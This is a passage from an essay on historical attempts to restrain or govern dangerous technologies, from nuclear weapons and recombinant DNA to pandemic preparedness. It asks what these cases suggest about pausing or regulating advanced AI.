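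James Franck, the committee's chairman, took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. Franck left the report with an assistant, and nobody knows whether Stimson read it. The physicist Arthur Compton had attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. A committee advising Stimson had already recommended on 1 June that the military use the bomb on Japan without warning.

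Other eminent scientists then gave the government the opposite advice, so an official who read both papers could have cited distinguished physicists in support of either choice. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* on 16 June that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The panel, whose other two members were Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, did advise telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used, but also said that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems it raised.

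The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, so the forecast of an arms race was accurate. The scientists' advice is much harder to judge, because relations with the Soviet Union might have broken down even after a demonstration, and a failed demonstration could have prolonged the war. They were clearly too late to influence the decision, since they wrote 10 days after Stimson's advisers had made their recommendation. When they published the report in 1946, military censors removed several passages. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that some of these were purely political, including a warning that using the bomb might destroy the chance of an agreement.

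### The Asilomar conference

Biologists faced a similar choice in the early 1970s, after the researcher Janet Mertz discovered an easy way to join DNA from different organisms. Until then, technical barriers had made the dangers of such combinations seem distant, according to Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*. Now some researchers feared that adding genes to laboratory bacteria might create new diseases (Michigan Public, 2025). In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they had discussed the risks.

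Researchers did stop. On 24 February 1975, about 150 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar on the California coast (Greenfieldboyce, 2025, *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits*). According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, Berg noticed that the scientists readily admitted the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own. They also worried about politicians, and one warned that doing nothing would lead to a public backlash and legislation. A non-scientist who attended writes in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that the organisers had asked him to explain how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped.

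The scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment, but to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into binding guidelines for anyone it funded. It began relaxing them in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most routine experiments.

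Scientists set the limits early and largely followed them, but the danger turned out to be very small. Grace also studied this case, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Asilomar describes the specific hazards that prompted the conference as effectively nonexistent. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists could have known that in 1975.

The later relaxation of the rules provides some evidence of whether they were needed, despite the preparedness paradox. After the NIH loosened them, many more laboratories took up the work and no epidemic followed, which suggests that strict containment was not all that had prevented one. The comparison isn't perfect, because researchers had also learned which precautions mattered, and MIRI credits the conference with improving laboratory safety in general.

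Being wrong also did fairly little harm. The original pause lasted about seven months, and the NIH could revise its guidelines without going to Congress. Biologists lost some time and had to pay for special laboratories, but they gained evidence and then dropped the precautions they didn't need. The pause and the guidelines are good examples of the reversible decisions that Collingridge recommended.

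Asilomar may have had more effect on politics than on disease. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. Grace, in a study for MIRI, concludes that the conference plausibly averted regulation and improved scientists' relations with the public. The study does not address whether the field needed regulation, so it does not settle whether this outcome was good for society. Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that the conference's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, rather than any rule they adopted there.

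Some critics think that was the purpose all along. Biosafety Now's *spineless again* quotes the historian Susan Wright, a member of the campaign group, as saying the meeting was designed to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. In her view, the organisers therefore had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses. Another historian, Charles Weiner, says the participants discussed the safety of the new tools but not what people would do with them (quoted in GMWatch, 2025).

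The most serious omission at Asilomar was biological weapons. While the biologists there discussed accidents, the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, despite having signed a treaty against biological weapons. Laboratory precautions could not stop a government that wanted to cause harm. Researchers who met at Asilomar for the conference's 50th anniversary in February 2025 put biological weapons on the agenda, as Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes. They also invited more than 300 people, including regulators, social scientists and artists.

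### Pauses on dangerous pathogen research

Two teams had already made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals when virologists agreed to pause such work. In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers promised to stop for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. American advisers first asked journals to leave the methods out of the teams' papers, then changed their minds, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

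The US government imposed the next pause itself. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The NIH later let 10 of the 21 affected projects continue, judging some of them useful for protecting public health. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing risky proposals individually before funding them.

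In May 2025, President Trump returned to a broad halt, ordering agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind until the White House wrote a new policy, due within 120 days. The order also called for a plan to govern research that the government doesn't fund, which the earlier rules had largely left out because they relied on the threat of losing federal grants.

These pauses stopped some experiments, and the first two gave officials time to write rules. Nobody can show that any of them prevented an outbreak. The pauses may also have delayed research that would help people recognise or treat a dangerous new virus. Unlike the biologists of the 1970s, virologists have not agreed on how large the danger is. Eleven years after the first funding pause, officials were still deciding which experiments the rules should cover.

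### Would AI researchers be able to do the same?

Successful self-restraint is unusual. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases that somewhat resemble AI development, including Szilard's campaign and Asilomar. Self-restraint was more likely to succeed when the risks were obvious, the field was small, and governments seemed ready to step in. Support from respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals also helped.

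AI meets some of these conditions. The risks have been easier to see since Claude Mythos Preview showed its hacking abilities. Respected scientists have spoken out, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers. The threat of government action has also been more credible since the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026, though the White House still says it prefers cooperation to regulation.

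An agreement among the leading AI companies would only gain time. It would need few signatures, because a handful of companies train the strongest models. But AI's main techniques are widely known, so many more people could refuse to cooperate, as Joliot-Curie did in Paris in 1939. His refusal alone was enough to end Szilard's plan to keep fission research secret.

AI also lacks gatekeepers like the ones that helped physicists and biologists. Breit could reach nearly all American physics through a few journal editors, and the NIH could threaten to withhold grants. AI companies get their money from customers and investors and can release a model without a journal's approval. Chip makers and cloud providers have more control over them, but those firms profit when AI companies expand. That leaves governments as the most plausible gatekeepers.

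AI differs from the earlier cases most in the commercial pressure involved. Private companies had little stake in genetic engineering in 1975, but according to Inf'OGM (2025), a French campaign site, they are now everywhere in biotechnology. Even in 1939, the hope of developing nuclear power gave the French a reason to publish. AI companies have far more money at stake and release new models within weeks of one another, so a company that held back alone could lose customers, staff and investors within months.

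Szilard and Breit understood that scientists could lose out by not publishing. Breit protected authors' claims to have made a discovery first, and Szilard suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing. AI companies would need something similar, such as a rule that also binds their competitors, or a government contract that pays for safety work during a delay.

The earlier agreements also required less than many people now want from AI companies. American physicists stopped publishing but kept working, and Breit's committee probably did not delay the bomb. Biologists paused certain experiments for months and then did most of them in safer laboratories. Advocates of an AI pause want companies to stop building their most valuable product, possibly for years. Companies could more easily agree to smaller limits, such as testing dangerous abilities only on isolated computers or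 delaying a model's release until software firms have fixed the flaws it found.

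## Did treaties and international control arrive in time?

Governments, unlike scientists, can inspect factories and punish countries that break an agreement. But they have rarely had international rules ready before a dangerous weapon appeared. When the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, no treaty covered nuclear weapons, although the Franck Report, signed by Leo Szilard and other scientists, had warned of an arms race. A treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons took effect almost 25 years after the bombing.

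### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

A few people tried to start sooner. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks on controlling it, but both refused. That September the American science officials Vannevar Bush and James Conant predicted that other countries could catch up within three or four years, according to the official history *The Manhattan Project*. Their prediction was about right, since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949.

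The first detailed plan for international control of atomic energy, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, came in March 1946. Robert Oppenheimer and a small group of experts wrote most of it. They had set out to design an inspection system but concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard. If countries ran their own uranium plants and merely promised not to make bombs, each would suspect the others and be tempted to cheat.

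The experts proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would carry out all the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines, run every plant that could make bomb material, and do all research on nuclear explosives. Countries could run safer reactors under licence. The Authority would keep revising which activities counted as dangerous, because new discoveries might make a safe one dangerous.

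The Authority would also have spread its plants among many countries. A government that wanted bombs would then have had to openly seize a plant or a mine, and the others would have known at once what it was doing. The plan would have given other countries more warning time, though it could not have made bombs impossible.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the United States hand over its plants and bombs to an international authority in stages, starting with control of raw materials. If the plan collapsed halfway, the main facilities would still be on American soil. The report predicted that the American monopoly would fade within five to 20 years anyway.

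Two of the plan's technical assumptions were wrong. The experts thought they could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it unusable in a bomb, but this is impossible. They also thought uranium was rare enough to control. Prospectors had found far more of it by the 1950s (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*), so owning all the mines was no longer practical. Even if every country had accepted the plan, the Authority would have had to change it within about a decade.

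### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but left mining and refining to private companies. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to stop members of the Security Council from vetoing punishment. The first step would be a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, and the United States could keep making bombs for most of the transition.

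Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied by proposing the opposite order. Countries would destroy all their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each would punish its own violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States was the only country with bombs, so it would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

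In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

### Why the plan failed

Some people blamed Baruch's terms. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to start by giving up its only two bargaining chips, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Critics also thought the fight over the veto was pointless, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever happened in the Security Council. But Baruch had emphasized the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

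Softer terms might not have helped, because Stalin wanted a bomb. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, papers from Stalin's archive show that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. The approval may have been tactical, since it came after a Soviet scientist had warned that opposing all inspection made the Soviet position look weak. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up on building a bomb.

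Inspection also created a problem that better diplomacy could not easily have solved. Inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would have learned where the Soviet plants were, which would have helped the United States bomb them. Political scientists call this a trade-off between transparency and security.

Finally, many American officials saw little reason to give up a lead they expected to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and good uranium it needed to build a bomb. One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

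Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, but very different circumstances might have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides. Stalin's early decision to build a bomb seems to have been the hardest obstacle to overcome. The American lead in 1946 also ruled out the kind of bargain MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, in which rivals agree to share power before they know who will win. Bohr's approach would have come earlier, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted it.

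The arms race followed quickly, and nuclear arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Several American generals and writers called for a preventive war on the Soviet Union. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would use atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear plants unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. The public did not want another war, and for most of the American nuclear monopoly the military had too few bombs and did not know where to aim them.

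### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was much weaker than the body Oppenheimer had wanted. It could inspect nuclear sites but didn't own them. China's first nuclear test in 1964 surprised Washington and Moscow, and the two rivals began working together to stop more countries from building nuclear weapons.

Countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968, after negotiations that had run through much of the decade, and it took effect in 1970. Defense One's *What a Major Arms Control Treaty Teaches Us About the Iran Deal* (2015) shows the signing ceremony. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but had to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear sites. In return, they could get help with peaceful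 nuclear technology.

In March 1963, Kennedy told reporters he feared there would be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15, 20 or 25 at some point in the 1970s (*The President's News Conference*). In January 2026 there were nine, with about 12,187 warheads between them (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

Comparing Kennedy's warning with today's nine nuclear-armed states makes the Non-Proliferation Treaty look more effective than it was. Kennedy was warning of what might happen without a ban on nuclear tests, and governments agreed on a partial ban five months later. Five of the nine states had the bomb before the treaty existed, and three others, Israel, India and Pakistan, never joined it. The ninth, North Korea, joined, cheated, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

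### How much did the treaty do?

Sceptics say that countries join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because they don't want nuclear weapons anyway. If so, the low rate of bomb-building among members reflects who chose to join rather than the treaty's effect. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reviews 13 statistical studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

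The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to deal with the sceptics' objection. They estimated how likely each country was to join in a given year, then compared members with non-members that looked alike on that and other measures. A non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member had a 1.14 percent chance. If p is the yearly chance and it stays constant, the chance of pursuing them at some point in ten years is

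1 − (1 − p)^10,

or about 50 percent for a non-member and 11 percent for a member.

But two countries can look alike in the data when only one of them wants a bomb, because governments that want one have good reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference of this kind would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. A smaller one could still have led them to overestimate the treaty's effect.

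Countries also faced other pressures not to build nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed South Korea, which depended on American troops, to abandon a weapons project, and South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975. This counts as a success for the treaty in the statistics, although the alliance was much of the reason. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Cost explains less of the restraint, because dozens of countries could afford a bomb and have not built one.

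One theory is that nuclear weapons spread slowly mostly because the superpowers restrained their own allies during the Cold War. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* objects that the treaty remained in force after the Cold War ended, and that China, France, Argentina and Brazil joined it then. It argues that inspections made outside pressure more effective by showing governments where to apply it. IAEA reports from 2003, for example, described much of a secret Iranian programme and led to sanctions. The treaty probably slowed the spread, but nobody can say by how much, partly because it worked alongside threats and alliances that would have existed without it.

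### Rules written after failures

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. Seven countries began the talks, far fewer than a worldwide treaty requires. The members can relax their rules, and in 2008 they made an exception for India.

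Iraq exposed a worse weakness. It belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections, but the inspectors mostly checked the sites Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme, and experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. The war had begun over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, so the discovery was partly luck.

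The IAEA then began checking whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, but only in countries that agree to it. By 2021, 133 countries had agreed. Syria had not, and the IAEA largely missed the reactor that Israel bombed there.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have recently found it harder to agree. Their review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022, as Goodman (2026) reported in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. Inspections continue under existing agreements, but new worldwide rules look unlikely soon.

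### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. Governments negotiated it in about three years, partly because many generals thought such weapons had little military use. The treaty did not include inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded the secret programme that the scientists at Asilomar had overlooked, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Russia's president admitted the truth in 1992. Governments later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

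The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer. Governments opened it for signature in 1993, after armies had used gas on a huge scale in the First World War and Iraq had used it again in the 1980s. This time they created an inspectorate. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. That total covers only declared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stocks it had declared, but later used sarin again.

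*Our WMD treaties are working* judges the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons effective overall, though some more than others. This judgment is easier to accept for chemical weapons than for biological ones. Inspectors can count chemical shells and watch them being incinerated, but a laboratory that grows anthrax for a weapon can look much like one that makes vaccines.

### How long the rules took

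In 1899, governments at The Hague agreed to ban projectiles that spread poison gas, before any army had used them on a large scale. At Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders on the ground, which the wording did not cover, and both sides soon fired gas shells despite the ban. A 1967 ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit has lasted better, probably because countries can deliver them well enough with missiles on land and in submarines.

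The table shows the years from each weapon's first use or test to the year a rule took effect.

| Weapon and rule | First use or test | Rule took effect | Years between | Verification | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells: ban on use | 1915 | 1900 | Rule came 15 years earlier | None | Both sides in the First World War |
| Chemical and biological weapons: ban on use in war | 1915 | 1928 | 13 | None | Italy, Iraq |
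| Nuclear weapons: ban on more countries getting them | 1945 | 1970 | 25 | Inspections, stronger since 1997 | Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and others |
| Biological weapons: ban on possession | 1915 | 1975 | 60 | None | Soviet Union |
| Chemical weapons: ban on possession | 1915 | 1997 | 82 | Inspections and supervised destruction | Syria |

A treaty doesn't have to take as long as these delays, because for much of that time governments weren't trying to write one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect about a decade after the early talks and 20 months after it was signed. An AI treaty that moved at the same speed from today would take effect around 2036. That is slightly before Ord's median date for transformative AI, but about nine years after the date that Lifland and colleagues now think most likely for an AI that outperforms the best human researchers.

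AI may also be harder to control than nuclear weapons were. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies build it, that outsiders can't detect it as easily as a nuclear test, and that it may not cause a visible disaster before governments have to act. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, but nobody knows of a similar limit for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers who draw on this history mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, though some want to revive the idea of an international authority.

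The faster steps in this history involved small groups or existing procedures. Oppenheimer's group wrote its plan in about two months, and a few exporters agreed on nuclear trade rules within four years of India's test. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 20 months to add that family of chemicals to its list of controlled substances. They didn't need a new treaty because the convention already had a procedure for changing the list. An AI agreement would need a similar but much faster procedure, since the leading companies can release several new models within a month.

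## Did government preparedness programmes work when they were tested?

Governments can build shelters, stockpile vaccines and rehearse emergencies without waiting for other countries to sign a treaty. Several have done so for attacks and outbreaks whose timing nobody could predict. No nuclear war tested the shelters, and two American vaccination campaigns prepared people for diseases that never spread. Covid-19 was a much better test, because it arrived a few months after researchers had scored almost every country's readiness for a pandemic.

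### Nuclear shelters

A shelter does most good some distance from a nuclear explosion, where the main danger is fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts down afterwards. Its radiation fades quickly. If R₁ is the dose rate one hour after the explosion, the rate after t hours is roughly

R = R₁ × t^(−1.2).

The dose rate from nuclear fallout falls to about a tenth of its one-hour level after seven hours and a hundredth after two days. Someone who stayed outdoors from the first hour onwards would receive more than half of their total dose in the first two days, so even a short stay behind thick concrete could save many lives. Close to the explosion, blast and fire would kill many people even in basements. Survivors everywhere would still need food and hospitals when they came out.

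American schools in the 1950s also taught children to duck under their desks in a nuclear attack. This would have been useless near the explosion but made some sense further away, because the flash arrives before the blast wave that shatters windows. When a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, a teacher who saw the flash told her pupils to get under their desks. The shock wave then broke the windows, and the glass cut the teacher, who had stayed standing, but none of the children.

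Switzerland built the most complete shelter system. A law of 4 October 1963 required a protected place for every inhabitant, according to Swissinfo. People who build homes in areas with too few places must still add a shelter or pay 1,400 francs per place, which helps to fund public shelters. By 2006 the country had places for 114 percent of its population, against about 81 percent in Sweden and 70 percent in Finland. It now has more than 370,000 shelters, according to *How Switzerland became the nuclear bomb shelter capital of the world* (Schmitz, 2026).

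The shelters were therefore in place, and most could be reached within the half-hour or less that a missile attack might allow. In *Shelters for the population*, the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection promises a high chance of survival in most threat situations. But the office is describing its own programme, and no attack has tested this claim.

The cost is easier to estimate. If each of nine million places cost 1,400 francs, the total would be 12.6 billion francs, or about 23 francs per resident per year over 60 years. That may be a low price for protection against nuclear attack, but nobody knows how likely an attack was.

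Many of the shelters are wearing out. Some small private ones have ventilation units more than 40 years old, and manufacturers no longer make replacements. Swissinfo reports that the federal and cantonal governments want to abolish private shelters with fewer than seven places because refitting them is not worth the cost. The federal government has also decided to invest heavily in its older public shelters.

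### Two vaccination campaigns without an epidemic

Early in 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus related to strains found in pigs. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which killed an estimated 546,000 Americans. Before 1976, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, American officials had mostly waited for a new flu virus to appear before planning for a pandemic, even though the surgeon general had proposed a framework in 1960. This time they wanted to act before a pandemic began.

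Some experts also thought a pandemic was due. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote that February that flu pandemics came every 11 years, as Sencer and Millar (2006) recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. The last one had begun in 1968, so the next should have arrived in about 1979, but it came in 2009.

President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and vaccinations began in October, but the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. More than 45 million people had been vaccinated by December, when officials suspended the campaign because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. *Vaccine Hesitancy* estimates about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases. Between 3 and 10 percent of people with the syndrome die, according to *Risk of Guillain-Barré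 syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination*, so the campaign may have killed between 14 and 45 people.

Ford's decision may still have been reasonable. If there was a one in 100 chance of another pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918, the expected number of American deaths was 5,460. A vaccine that prevented even 1 percent of those deaths would, on average, have prevented more deaths than it caused.

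The government probably erred by treating making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision. Manufacturing took a long time, so it had to start early. Injecting people was much quicker, since clinics reached 45 million of them in about ten weeks. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, came to favour storing the flu vaccine until the virus spread. Waiting for a trigger, such as an outbreak in a second place, would have avoided the harm. Waiting was also risky, because flu can cross a country in weeks and people need time to develop immunity, but by October the virus had been absent for months.

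David Sencer, who ran the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and was one of the campaign's main advocates, lost his job the following year. Officials who see a colleague dismissed over a false alarm have a reason to react more slowly to the next warning.

The United States also prepared for smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. After the attacks of September 2001, officials worried that terrorists or a hostile state might have kept some of the virus. In January 2003 the government began offering the vaccine to about 500,000 health workers, who would treat the first patients. Fewer than 40,000 accepted it. The vaccine could cause serious side effects, including inflammation of the heart, and Congress did not set up a compensation scheme until April.

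Refusing was a sensible choice for many of them. In *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*, Meltzer (2003), a researcher at the CDC, compared the risk of the disease with the risk of the vaccine. Suppose there was a one in 10 chance of an attack that infected 1,000 of 280 million Americans. The average person's chance of being among the 1,000 was then

1/10 × 1,000/280,000,000,

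or one in 2.8 million, which was lower than the risk of a serious reaction to the vaccine. A health worker faced more danger than the average person, but Meltzer calculated that vaccination was worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack was above one in 1,000 and the worker's own chance of meeting an infectious patient was above one in 100.

After exposure to smallpox, however, the vaccine was almost always worth having, because it can still prevent the disease if people receive it within a few days. A government with enough stored doses and staff ready to give them could therefore wait for the first case, as it could have in 1976.

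### The index that ranked the United States first

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. It gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, the strength of their health systems, their compliance with international norms, and their wider political and social risks. The United States came first with 83.5. The average was about 40, and the index warned that the world as a whole was poorly prepared.

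Covid-19 appeared two months later. Early results showed that countries with higher scores on the index tended to have more deaths, when a useful index should have predicted fewer. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index and a World Health Organization (WHO) assessment with reported deaths per million up to July 2020. The correlation with deaths was 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the WHO assessment, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a positive number means that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths.

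The results depended partly on when researchers measured them. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) repeated the comparison for major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation between preparedness and deaths was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. The virus had reached some well-prepared countries first, so they had more deaths at the start.

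The early studies also relied on official death counts. A country with few tests and poor records may miss most of its Covid deaths, which makes it look safer than a country that counts them properly. Covid was also far more dangerous for old people, and richer countries, which tend to score well, have older populations. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) concluded that misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks explained much of the odd result.

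Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both problems in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used estimates of excess deaths in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. They then calculated how many people would have died of Covid in each country if each age group had died at the American rate. If u is the American death rate in an age group and p is the number of people of that age in the country, the ratio they compared was

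excess deaths / sum of (u × p) over all age groups.

For example, a country scores 2 if American rates would predict 5,000 deaths but it had 10,000 excess deaths. Before the adjustment for age, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to do better. Allowing for national income, each five extra points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. A country 20 points ahead of another would therefore have a ratio about 0.84 lower, a large difference when the world average was 1.79.

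A later analysis, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, made the corrections one at a time, using deaths in the first 300 days after each country's first case. In the reported figures, each 10 percent step up the index was associated with about 3 percent more deaths. Adding the deaths that governments missed changed this to 7 percent fewer, and adjusting for age as well changed it to 10 percent fewer. Only the last result was strong enough to suggest a real link, and only barely.

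The evidence is not conclusive. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced their excess-death estimates with those of the WHO or *The Economist*, the link disappeared. These depend more on reported deaths, which may make them less accurate. But every excess-death estimate for a country with poor records comes from a model, and the choice of model can create or hide a link. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index.

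One part of the index did predict deaths, whichever estimates were used. It covers the conditions a health service works in, such as government effectiveness, inequality and the quality of infrastructure. Its correlation with the death ratio was −0.59, compared with −0.27 for emergency planning. Scores for rehearsing plans had no clear link with deaths. A competent government may be good at many things, including emergencies, so we can't conclude from these correlations that improving any single item would have saved lives.

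The United States still ranked first in the 2021 index, but 40 of the 57 rich countries in the study had lower death ratios. Ledesma and colleagues blame differing state policies, rules that delayed early testing, and mixed messages from officials. The index had measured what the country could do, but its leaders used much of that ability late or badly. Someone who measured readiness for superintelligence by counting laws, laboratories and advisory committees could also overlook whether leaders would use them well and in time.

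Plans also failed people who could not follow them. The PRIME Commission, a project of the National University of Singapore and *The Lancet*, studied 20 countries and found that many had relied on technical plans that left millions exposed (Cullinan, 2026, *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*). People in crowded flats couldn't isolate, Indonesians without an identity number couldn't get vaccinated, and some households in Ethiopia and Mozambique went hungry within days of a lockdown. Countries that did better, such as New Zealand, South Korea, Finland and Bhutan, had universal health coverage, payments for people who couldn't work, and public trust in institutions.

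### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed a pandemic in 2019, in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. More than a dozen federal agencies took part, along with several states and hospitals. In the scenario, tourists carried a new flu virus out of China, and when officials declared a pandemic 47 days later, they expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. An unofficial summary, *Crimson Contagion*, gives totals of 7.7 million people in hospital and 586,000 dead.

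HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (October 2019) found that the government lacked the money to respond to a severe flu pandemic and that participants in the exercise did not know which agency was responsible for what. According to HuffPost, which cited the *New York Times*, the Trump administration then did little about many of the lessons.

Officials had very little time. The CDC learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 30 December, and the final version of HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) is dated January, the month the virus reached the United States. Nobody could have won new funding from Congress and built mask factories in under three months, but the government could have settled who was in charge. In March 2020, during the emergency, it moved the lead role from HHS to the Federal Emergency Management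 Agency.

Many of the weaknesses were also familiar before 2019. The Democratic majority on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) concluded that experts had warned for decades about poor planning and failures to learn from earlier responses. *Biodefense* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, describes a range of joint plans that federal agencies had for serious biological incidents. An exercise can reveal that such plans don't work, but the exercise is useful only if someone with authority and money has to fix the problems by a set date.

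### The vaccine that was almost ready

Scientists released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within a day, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health had designed a protein for a vaccine. They began production with Moderna within five days, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 66 days after the release.

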